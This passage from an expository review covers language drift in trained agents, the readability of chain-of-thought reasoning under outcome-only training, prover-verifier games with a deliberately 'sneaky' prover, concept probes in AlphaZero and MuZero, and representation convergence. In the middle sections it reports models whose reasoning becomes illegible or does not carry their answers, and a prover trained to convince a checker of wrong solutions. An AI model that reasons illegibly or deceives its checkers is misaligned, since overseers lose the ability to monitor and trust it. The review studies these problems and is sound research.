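| With a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
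| With rewards for fluency and for fitting the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When training rewarded only the German, the English score fell by more than half while the German improved. One pair of networks used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions where the human translation had "child". In the examples Lee and colleagues print, the German network still correctly produced "kind" (German for "child").

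The fluency reward repaired grammar more than content. On a separate set of sentences from recorded talks, the English network reproduced 72 per cent of articles and similar words, up from 57 per cent. It reproduced 39 per cent of nouns, up from 38, and 21 per cent of adjectives, down from 32. Adding the picture reward raised these last two figures to 43 and 33 per cent. The picture reward did little without the fluency reward, giving an English score of only 14.2.

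In this game, the English and the German improved together, so the constraints did not make the translations worse. The photograph helps check meaning because neither network can alter it, but it can check only what a camera shows, such as a black jacket. It would be less useful for checking a word about the strength of a seam.

Other methods limit what training can change. Lazaridou and colleagues froze an English captioner, had it propose 20 sentences, and trained only a component that chose among them. With the best version, people picked the right picture 86 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the captioner before game training and 62 per cent when training could change the captioner freely. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) starts from a network trained on human data and alternates training on the task with periods of imitation. In *Supervised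 Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues combined this with an older method that trains on the task and on human examples at the same time. They found that the older method tends to collapse late in training, while the alternating one ends up fitting human text less well.

Training the agents on more than one task can also limit drift. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) prove this for a very small game in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Each shape has one right button. Suppose the executor starts by obeying the words 70 per cent of the time, while the instructor sends the right words only 20 per cent of the time. Because the instructor is usually wrong, the executor earns more by doing the opposite of what the words mean.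 Meanwhile, the instructor is learning to send the right words, because the executor usually obeys. The agent that starts further from 50 per cent keeps its habit, and the other adapts to it. Here the instructor starts 30 points away and the executor 20, so the pair ends with a perfect score but with "red" meaning blue.

Jacob and colleagues analyze what happens when a second task is added that pairs the shapes and buttons the other way. It has its own instructor, which starts with the same habits as the first, but both tasks share the executor. At first the two instructors' effects on the executor cancel out, so its understanding of the words stays the same while the instructors learn to use them as it does. They prove that the executor then keeps the ordinary meanings, provided it began by obeying more than half the time.

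Jacob and colleagues also tried a strategy game in which an instructor picks from 500 instructions written by people and an executor commands an army. The wording was fixed, so only the meanings could drift. After training on one version of the game, some executors gave orders that no longer matched the instructions. "Swordman" was especially prone to change. Jacob and colleagues suggest this was because spearmen were slightly stronger, so an executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" did unexpectedly well. The robot's "fragile" similarly changed because the new meaning worked better in its job. Training on three versions of the game reduced such mismatches by about a third. It also raised the executor's win rate from 48 to 61 per cent when it was paired with an instructor that had only imitated people.

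This agrees with the argument from value equivalence that an agent with more varied work has reason to keep more distinctions. But the variety has to involve the word in question. For example, a depot robot that lifted parcels in ten buildings would still have no use for the staff's meaning of "fragile".

### When only the final answer counts

Today's language models are trained differently from the agents in these games. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then gives an answer, which a program checks. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so training does not directly reward or penalize the wording of the reasoning. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it is a form of outcome-only training.

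Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask how far such training allows a model's language to move. They define drift as

drift = average over prompts of Σ P(*z*, *y*) × ln [P(*z*, *y*) ÷ π(*z*, *y*)]

where *z* is a chain of thought, *y* is an answer, P is the probability that a person would write that pair in reply to the prompt, and π is the probability that the model would. The sum covers every possible pair. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat.

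Drift is zero if the model writes each text exactly as often as people do. It grows without limit as the model's chance of writing something that people sometimes write falls to zero. Drift therefore measures how much a model's output differs from human writing, not how hard it is to read. A model that always chose the same one of two equally ordinary phrasings could be easy to read and still have infinite drift.

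Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. For each prompt, a model could write the reasoning that people would be least likely to write and follow it with the best answer. As this behaviour is mixed into the starting model in larger and larger proportions, the reward never falls, because it depends only on the answer, but the drift grows without limit.

The second theorem is that drift from human usage has a limit under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples of reasoning and answers. The limit exists because the examples are a fixed distance from human usage and, in the theorem's idealised training, the model never fits them worse than it did at the start. The limit may still be high if the examples are odd or the starting model is poor.

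Both results concern the worst case. The first does not imply that a real training run will move toward the least human text, and Sullivan and Koller note that an imitation run can drift more than an RLVR run on the same task. They also cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They hypothesize that drift appears when the task is new to the model. When the model can nearly do the task already, training only has to bring out existing behaviour. Otherwise, training has to find new behaviour, which may bring new ways of writing with it.

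### Thirty runs on three small models

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times by imitation, for a total of 30 runs.

The task was less new to Qwen than to the others. Before training, all three models would answer a question, then invent and answer more questions. Qwen already solved about 61 per cent of the problems if a correct answer at the beginning or end of this text is counted. After RLVR it scored 79 per cent, and the researchers estimate that about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering the question. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more of the arithmetic.

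Nobody can compute the distance from all human writing, so Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small instruction-tuned models read each piece without the original question and predicted the answer of the model that wrote it. A prediction counted as correct if it matched that model's answer, even if the answer was wrong.

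The last two columns of the table give the area between the guessing curves for RLVR and for imitation. A negative number means reasoning from the RLVR runs was harder to follow.

| Model | Solved before training | After RLVR | After imitation | Outside readers | Readers from sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
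| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The outside readers had more trouble with RLVR reasoning from Llama and Gemma, but Qwen's showed almost no difference. The pattern was the same when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of each model with similar scores on the task (−0.28, −0.18 and 0.01). They also checked that the models were using their chains of thought. When they replaced a chain of thought with one from a different problem, the model's original answer became less probable.

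The sibling readers were other runs of the same model with the same kind of training. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR runs were worse at following each other's output than imitation runs were, which suggests that each RLVR run had drifted in its own direction. If people had the same difficulty, staff who had learned to read one robot's messages might have to learn again for another robot of the same make.

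The results fit the hypothesis, but the task was familiar to only one of the three models, Qwen, so any other difference between Qwen and the rest could also explain them. A reader's guess may also fail because the decisive calculation comes late in the text, rather than because the words are strange. The examples Sullivan and Koller print are stilted but readable. In one, a dog's owner gets 30 per cent off a $100 grooming bill, and the RLVR-trained Llama gives the right answer, $70, but first writes "The total cost of the dog is $100", which a person could take to mean the price of the dog itself.

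### Does readable language have to cost performance?

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is that, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward. They conclude that restraining language drift always restrains performance, and suggest that developers may therefore have to give up readable reasoning as models advance.

A small calculation shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose people faced with a yes-or-no question all write the same clear paragraph of reasoning, after which half answer "yes" and half "no". The right answer is "yes". A model copies the paragraph word for word and answers "yes" 99 per cent of the time. Its drift is

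0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.01) = 1.61 nats.

If it answers "yes" 99.99 per cent of the time, its drift is 3.91 nats. The reward has risen by about one percentage point and the drift has more than doubled, but the wording of its reasoning hasn't changed. As the model approaches certainty, its drift approaches infinity. Any limit on drift therefore keeps the model short of certainty, which limits its reward, as the theorem requires. For example, a limit of 2 nats would allow the model to answer "yes" 99 per cent of the time, but not 99.99 per cent.

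The theorem doesn't apply to a limit on the reasoning alone. Under the theory, a model could write each chain of thought exactly as often as humans do, then always give the best answer and earn the highest possible reward. This wouldn't be easy in practice, because real models need their reasoning to reach the answer. Experiments are needed to measure how difficult it is, and Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested this theorem on trained models.

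They acknowledge that the drift in the proof can lie wholly in the answers, but argue that it is still language drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. If a model writes that reasoning and then answers correctly, they say, its words must have come to mean something else. The argument has some force for models that imitate typical human mistakes, but a model could also write sound reasoning of a kind that people rarely produce. A clear proof of a theorem that nobody had been able to prove would be very improbable as human writing, but mathematicians could still follow it.

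### What readability has cost in practice

Direct evidence is mixed on whether rewarding a model for keeping to one language hurts its performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RLVR, switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller report that when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language in training DeepSeek-R1, readability improved but performance suffered. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), by contrast, cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding only accuracy eliminated language consistency, and adding a reward for consistency restored it with no loss of accuracy. It is also uncertain whether mixing languages is an example of drift, since bilingual people do it too.

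Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found a larger effect. They trained OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones where an agent would most need to ask for help.

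Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model in a prover-verifier game, which repeats two steps:

- A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The large model, the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that do.

Each round trains the verifier on subtler errors, so the helpful prover has to convince a more careful verifier. By the end, contractors were as good at checking the prover's solutions as at checking those it wrote before training, and it solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the scores at about 60 per cent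 for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other model.

Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator learns to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator earns reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. In their experiments the solver scored 57.0 per cent and the translated solutions 56.9, while their own version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3. Some of that difference may be because the prover in their version couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test the translations on people.

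The translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a neater route to the same number and still earn full reward, because it only has to preserve the answer. That may be fine for checking sums. But a help request depends on what the agent is unsure about, so a translation that replaced the robot's uncertainty about the seam with a more ordinary concern would spoil the request. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a reporter that fails in much the same way, by predicting what a person would think.

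Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, show that rewarding a model directly for clearer reasoning need not reduce its accuracy. They gave a second model the first model's chain of thought with the answer removed, once with the original question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the second model reached the same answer both times. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on a small Qwen model made reasoning less sufficient on 17 of 40 tasks, such as rearranging a grid of numbers. Often the model wrote a vague plan and then gave an answer it could have reached without reasoning. Adding a reward for sufficiency made the reasoning clearer and left accuracy about the same.

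A model could score well on this test just by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues repeated the measurement after removing any paraphrase of the question. The reasoning still improved. They also showed the model worked examples before RLVR. On eight tasks where its reasoning had been almost useless to a reader, 512 examples raised sufficiency to about 75 per cent. They also raised accuracy, which had levelled off at about 30 per cent without them.

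Keeping reasoning readable has sometimes reduced performance a great deal and sometimes not at all, and the difference seems to depend more on the training method than on any fixed tradeoff. The cases with no loss come from small models and tasks with answers that a program can check, so they don't show what would happen with much larger models on problems that nobody can yet solve.

### Readers who know less than the writer

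A person helping an advanced agent may know less about the task than the agent does. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied this gap with 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate science and law school entrance tests. Two weaker models received the opening of a correct chain of thought and tried to finish the problem. Roytburg and colleagues defined transfer utility as the weaker models' average success over openings of different lengths.

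They report that the best performers ranked lowest in transfer utility, but the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility across all the models was weak, at −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81 per cent, came 11th of 12, and the smaller GPT-OSS model, second in accuracy, came ninth. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were next in accuracy, came first and third. Longer chains of thought usually helped the weaker models more. GPT-OSS-120B wrote concisely and may have left out steps that only the weaker models needed.

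Transfer utility also correlated with how well weak models could check the work. In mathematics, when a weak model flagged a mistake in a chain of thought, it was more often right if the writer had high transfer utility. In graduate science, the correlation disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. They suggest that the weak models lacked facts they couldn't have worked out from the writing, however clear it was. The depot's staff would likewise lack the facts to answer a well-worded question about suction cups if none of them had seen one lift a bag.

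Neither Roytburg and colleagues nor Sullivan and Koller used human readers. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions written for a small verifier also became easier for people to check, so machine readers can be a useful stand-in. But their contractors checked answers to school math problems, and the people in Lazaridou and colleagues' game chose between two pictures. None of these studies trained an agent to ask a person for help and then tested whether the person understood the request.

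The existing measures would need to change for that. A longer explanation may suit a weak model, but a depot worker with forty parcels waiting will read only one or two lines. Testing whether the reader can guess the writer's answer also works only if the writer has one. A robot that asks about a seam hasn't decided what to do, so the worker would have to show understanding in some other way, perhaps by naming the two grips the robot is choosing between and what could go wrong with each. Engineers could reward the robot when workers get this right. If they used a simulated worker to save time, it and the robot might settle on meanings that people don't share, as the players did with Mike's hat, so real workers would still have to read some of the questions.

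## Measurements of how far a network's concepts differ from human ones

Even a well-worded request may not reveal that the agent's category has changed, but researchers can look for the change in the network itself. A network turns each input, such as a picture of a parcel or a chess position, into lists of numbers called activations, one list per layer. A change in the network's concepts should change these numbers.

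### Reading a concept from the activations

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a human concept from a network's activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues applied probes to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. They defined each concept as a formula that gives a number for any position. For example, one formula gives 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 if it doesn't. They wrote 116 formulas themselves and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program.

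For each concept, they calculated its value in up to 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the 16,384 activations in one layer of AlphaZero's network. They then looked for weights that would turn the activations into the concept:

estimate = *w*₁ × activation₁ + *w*₂ × activation₂ + … + constant

A penalty on the weights makes the probe rely on few activations, and the network itself stays as it was. For concepts that take a range of values, the score on new positions is

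*r*² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

The board already contains all the information needed to work out each concept, so a network can't add any. But its layers can make that information easier to extract, and a probe is too simple to extract much itself. McGrath and colleagues therefore also ran probes on the raw board and on the untrained network. If a concept scores low on both and high after training, training has made it easier to extract.

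A probe may find a concept that the network doesn't use in its decisions. Probes also can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it, as the 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* warns. Suppose the parcel robot's breakage category and the staff's "fragile" agree on 90 per cent of parcels. A probe trained on the staff's labels could detect only the breakage category and still be right 90 per cent of the time, and an engineer might conclude that the robot had kept the staff's concept.

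To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and see whether the decision changes. It is hard to change one concept without changing another. In chess, for example, moving a threatened queen to safety puts its own king in check if the queen was shielding the king from attack. Researchers can alter the network's activations directly instead, but the network may then produce nonsense because such activations never occurred in training.

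A low score can also mean either that the network lacks the concept or that it stores the concept in a form that a weighted sum of a few activations can't recover.

### What became readable, and what faded

Many concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero's network until about 32,000 of the million training steps. Probe scores then rose quickly with further training, and usually levelled off by the tenth of the network's 20 layers. From 64,000 steps, probes could recover Stockfish's overall assessment of a position with an *r*² above 0.75. They could also read whether the side to move was in check, whether it could capture the opposing queen and whether it faced mate on the next move. After 128,000 steps, the relative piece values in AlphaZero's evaluations were close to those beginners learn.

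This is good evidence that a system can arrive at human concepts without human examples, as the natural latents argument would lead one to expect for at least some concepts. But a few concepts became harder to read from the network as its play improved. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read and then harder. Its material score, which values the pieces on the board, became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. A few other concepts, mostly about pawns, were never readable.

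The robot's concept of "fragile" drifted in a similar way, but the chess result has other possible explanations. AlphaZero's network may compute threats in its early layers, use them and then discard them, or store them in a more complex form. Stockfish's formula is also only one definition of a threat, and strong players might disagree with it too.

A probe's mistakes can reveal where two concepts differ. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe overrated White's position, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish resolves such exchanges by search, so its scoring formula doesn't need to anticipate them, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to look slightly ahead. An engineer at the depot could likewise list the parcels on which a probe for "fragile"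 does worst. If most of them were overfilled bags, she would have found the drift without relying on what the robot says.

Probes find only the concepts people think to look for. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations into recurring patterns without using human concepts, and most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

Probe results from one robot may not fully describe another robot of the same make. When McGrath and colleagues retrained AlphaZero from a different random start, human concepts developed in much the same way, but its move preferences did not. At one much-studied point in the opening, two training runs gave a particular reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and two others gave it less than 8 per cent.

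### Decoding the future that an agent imagines

AlphaZero plans ahead using the actual rules of chess, while its successor, MuZero, has to learn a model for planning. One part of MuZero turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. A third uses a hidden state to estimate which moves are promising and how well the game will go. Training improves the predictions of rewards, promising moves and how well the game will go, so a hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) says the agent can invent its own internal rules if they make its planning accurate.

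In theory, such a model could be value equivalent, predicting rewards correctly while leaving out everything else. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that trained models do not meet even that standard. They tested agents that balanced a pole, landed a simulated spacecraft or played the video game Breakout. The errors in predicted value were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the model predicted further ahead, up to the 5 or 10 steps used in training. They were also larger for sequences of actions that the agent rarely chose.

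This matters for help requests because an agent that asks for help is often considering something it doesn't usually do. If the parcel robot nearly always uses the suction cup and asks whether it should try the clamp, its forecast for the clamp is probably less reliable than its forecast for the suction cup.

Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture, to see what the hidden states contain (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024). They gave the model the moves of recorded games, had it predict the resulting hidden states, and compared the decoded pictures with the real positions after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures were accurate for a few steps and blurred by 20. The predicted games still followed the course of the real ones, so the model had learned much of the rules.

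The pictures were worse for the three video games. The ball in Breakout was missing even before the model predicted any steps ahead, and the scores, paddles and ghosts blurred or vanished in later steps. The pictures stayed close to the real game for about five steps, which is as far as the model had predicted in training. They were also worse for situations from the earliest games, which the final model no longer encountered.

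MuZero still plays well. Its search averages the values of many imagined states, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Guei and colleagues had the model continue past the end of Gomoku games, where no legal position exists. The pictures blurred, but the model still predicted the right winner for about ten steps.

An agent can therefore have a sound estimate that a plan will go badly without being able to predict how. If a worker asks the parcel robot what will happen to a bag 20 steps from now, the robot may have little to describe, even if its choice of grip is good. Small details, such as a strained seam, seem to degrade first. A viewer can at least tell from a blurred image that the prediction is unreliable, whereas a decoder that produced sentences might turn the same hidden state into a clear but wrong description. The robot would do better to describe only the next few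 steps and give its longer-term forecast as an estimate without details: "I think this bag will probably be damaged later, but I can't tell you how."

These pictures may be clearer than those an ordinary MuZero could provide, because training with a decoder pushes the hidden states to keep visible detail. The decoder did little harm to play. With it, MuZero was slightly stronger at Go, scored lower in Breakout (359, compared with 383 without it) and scored higher in Ms. Pac-Man (4,529, compared with 3,733). If an agent will have to show people what it expects, it seems sensible to train it with a decoder from the start.

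### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Probes and decoders describe a network's contents in human terms. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations. When AlphaZero searches for a move, it compares its preferred line of play with worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights *v*, with as few large entries as possible, such that

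*v* · (activations along the preferred line) ≥ *v* · (activations along a worse line)

at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A direction that satisfies this may capture the reason for the plan. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late.

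They then applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to another program, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the concept's positions and tested it on others, keeping the concept if the student improved more than it did after training on unrelated positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

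The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in the network's activations, first using AlphaZero's games and then using human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 candidates in every 1,000 would survive both filters.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

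| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before the lessons and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) after them. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which drew a pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

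The evidence is promising but thin. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles and this pattern of changes implies an error of at least 0.3. With the larger error, the gain would still probably not be due to chance, but its size would be much less certain. The grandmasters may also have improved partly by learning that AlphaZero's best move is often strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players of this standard already look for strange moves. The programs' lessons included a comparison with unrelated positions, and a similar comparison for the grandmasters would have helped to show how much of the gain came from this general lesson.

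Chess also makes this kind of teaching easier than it would be in a depot. The grandmaster has the same complete board position as AlphaZero, so whatever distinguishes one puzzle from another is there to find. A depot worker, by contrast, could not see a torn lining in any number of example pictures. The grandmasters were also experts who could spend a long time on each puzzle.

The method did not require a shared vocabulary, and it does not address how to create new words for machine concepts, which is a question for other research. The parcel robot could similarly show a worker eight full bags with the grip that worked for each, then test her on four more before relying on her answers about seams.

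### Are networks becoming more like one another?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different networks are moving towards the same concepts. They report that as vision models and language models grow, the two represent the distances between items more and more alike. They hypothesize that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. If they are right, this convergence would limit how strange any one agent's concepts could become.

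Whether the data support this depends on how we measure similarity. Suppose we could place eight kinds of parcel on a line by how alike they seem to the staff, and then by how alike they are in the robot's model.

| | Glasses | Vases | Laptops | Tablets | T-shirts | Jumpers | Books | Magazines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Robot | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 14 |

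A local measure checks whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both rows. Here each item's single nearest neighbour is the same in both, so agreement is perfect. A global measure compares all the distances between items, and the correlation between the two sets is only 0.20. The staff mainly divide the items by whether they are fragile, while the robot mainly divides them by whether they split or stay stiff. Both measures are valid, but only the global one detects the difference that spoils the robot's question.

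*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that global measures give positive scores even to unrelated networks, and that these scores rise with the size of the networks. One popular global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1. If two networks represent each of *n* items with *d* purely random numbers, their simplest CKA score is about *d* ÷ (*n* + *d*). For 1,000 items, that is 0.09 when *d* is 100 and 0.5 when *d* is 1,000. Local measures are much less affected. When a local measure compares each item's ten nearest neighbours, the expected overlap by chance is 10 in 999, or 1 per cent, whatever the value of *d*.

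Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 24-layer networks have 576.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that one network's numbers for a cat might be paired with the other's for a bridge. They repeated this many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. After the correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were near neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

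Researchers still disagree about whether networks' representations converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove a global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the rival measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

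Similarity may also come from how engineers build the networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models had a CKA similarity score of 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in how the models processed their inputs, before they reached a decision. CKA can be high for unrelated networks, so neither number is easy to interpret alone, but the comparison makes it risky to treat a high score as proof of shared concepts.

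Most of this research covers models that process fixed images or text. The parcel robot has a model that predicts the effects of actions, and according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence in such models remains largely unexplored.

### Do more accurate networks match people better?

Networks could converge with one another without converging with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes how to test whether models and brains approach the same representation of reality. If they do, whatever improves the models should also make them match brains better.

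In vision, recent gains in accuracy have come with a worse match to the brain. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compares about 370 image classifiers with recordings from a region of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. Of these classifiers, 111 were as accurate as people and 4 were more accurate, but the most accurate ones predicted the brain's responses poorly. EVA-02, a 2023 model with better-than-human accuracy, matched the recordings no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. The study measures neurons rather than concepts, but *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites related work by Kumar and colleagues on human judgements, in which higher accuracy did not necessarily bring a better match to people's sense of which images look alike.

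The choice of test can also determine whether a model appears to see like people. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) reports that some large vision models respond to clearly visible patterns much as people do, but that their responses bear little resemblance to people's when a pattern is almost too faint to see.

A better match also need not reduce accuracy. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes a method called gLocal, which rearranges a network's overall structure to fit human similarity judgements while keeping its local structure. Performance on other tasks stays the same or improves slightly. In the table of parcels, this would mean moving the laptops and tablets back beside the glasses and vases without separating either pair.

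The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because networks can match one another in which items they place close together while differing from people in their broader groupings. The local match between networks is fairly well established for images and text. The loss of match with people is well supported for image classifiers, but may not occur in every kind of agent.

### From a similarity score to a failed request

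None of these studies had a network ask a person for help, so the divergence they measured does not by itself show that requests would fail. In the Tangram experiments, one partner saw a figure as a monk and the other saw it as a machine gun, but the pair still found the right card, even though a probe comparing their ideas would have detected a mismatch.

Most similarity scores also average over many items, while an agent asks about only a few. Suppose the robot and the staff disagree about 10 parcels in 1,000, and the robot asks about 20, including all of those 10. Their categories agree on 99 per cent of parcels, but the staff misread half the questions, and the robot does no better than if it had guessed the grip. A second robot might disagree with the staff about 300 parcels in 1,000 but ask only about parcels on which they agree. A probe would show a much larger difference between its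 categories and the staff's, yet its questions would work. Engineers who want to predict whether requests will succeed should therefore measure agreement on the parcels the robot asks about.

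## Tests of methods that translate an agent's concepts for people

Engineers can get warning that a question about a bag will go wrong by measuring how often the robot and people classify well-chosen parcels the same way. The robot still needs a better question, but its category has no name. Researchers have tried choosing the closest existing phrase, coining a new word, and training one network to describe another's activity.

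### Matching beliefs instead of words

Translation software usually learns from pairs of equivalent sentences in two languages, but nobody has such pairs for messages that a network made up. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) therefore treats a message and a phrase as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

Suppose the parcel robot sends a private signal to a second robot that loads the cages. The belt again carries wine glasses, overfilled bags of T-shirts, boxed laptops and boxed books, in equal numbers. The robot signals for 90 per cent of the glasses and T-shirts and for 10 per cent of the laptops and books. A listener who knows these rates but can't see the parcel should put the chance that a signal is about glasses at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 45 per cent. The same calculation, applied to records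 of how the staff describe each kind of parcel, gives what a listener should believe on hearing one of their phrases.

The translation is the phrase with the smallest distance from the signal, where

distance = average over contexts of Σ B(*x*) × ln [B(*x*) ÷ B′(*x*)]

Here *x* is a situation the speaker might be in, B is the listener's belief after the signal, and B′ is the listener's belief after the phrase. A context is whatever the listener can already see, and this example has only one. The sum is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between B and B′.

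| Message | Glasses | T-shirts | Laptop | Books | Distance from signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's signal | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% | |
| "Fragile" | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% | 0.88 |
| "Bulging" | 8% | 75% | 8% | 8% | 0.48 |
| "Flimsy packaging" | 41% | 47% | 6% | 6% | 0.004 |

"Flimsy packaging" is the best match by a wide margin under the belief method, even if the staff seldom say it, because the result depends on which parcels people use a phrase for and not on how often they use it. Suppose the staff say "flimsy packaging" for 7 per cent of the glasses, 8 per cent of the T-shirts and 1 per cent of the boxes, but call 72 per cent of the glasses and laptops "fragile", and 8 per cent of everything else. When the robot signals, they would then say "fragile" 40 per cent of the time and "flimsy packaging" 7 per cent. A translator that chose the most common phrase would pick "fragile".

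Andreas and colleagues also prove that if payoffs run from 0 to 1 and listeners choose the best action given what they believe, a listener who hears the translation loses at most √(2 × distance) compared with one who understood the original. This limit is less than 0.09 for "flimsy packaging" but more than 1 for "fragile", where it guarantees nothing because no listener can lose more than 1 anyway.

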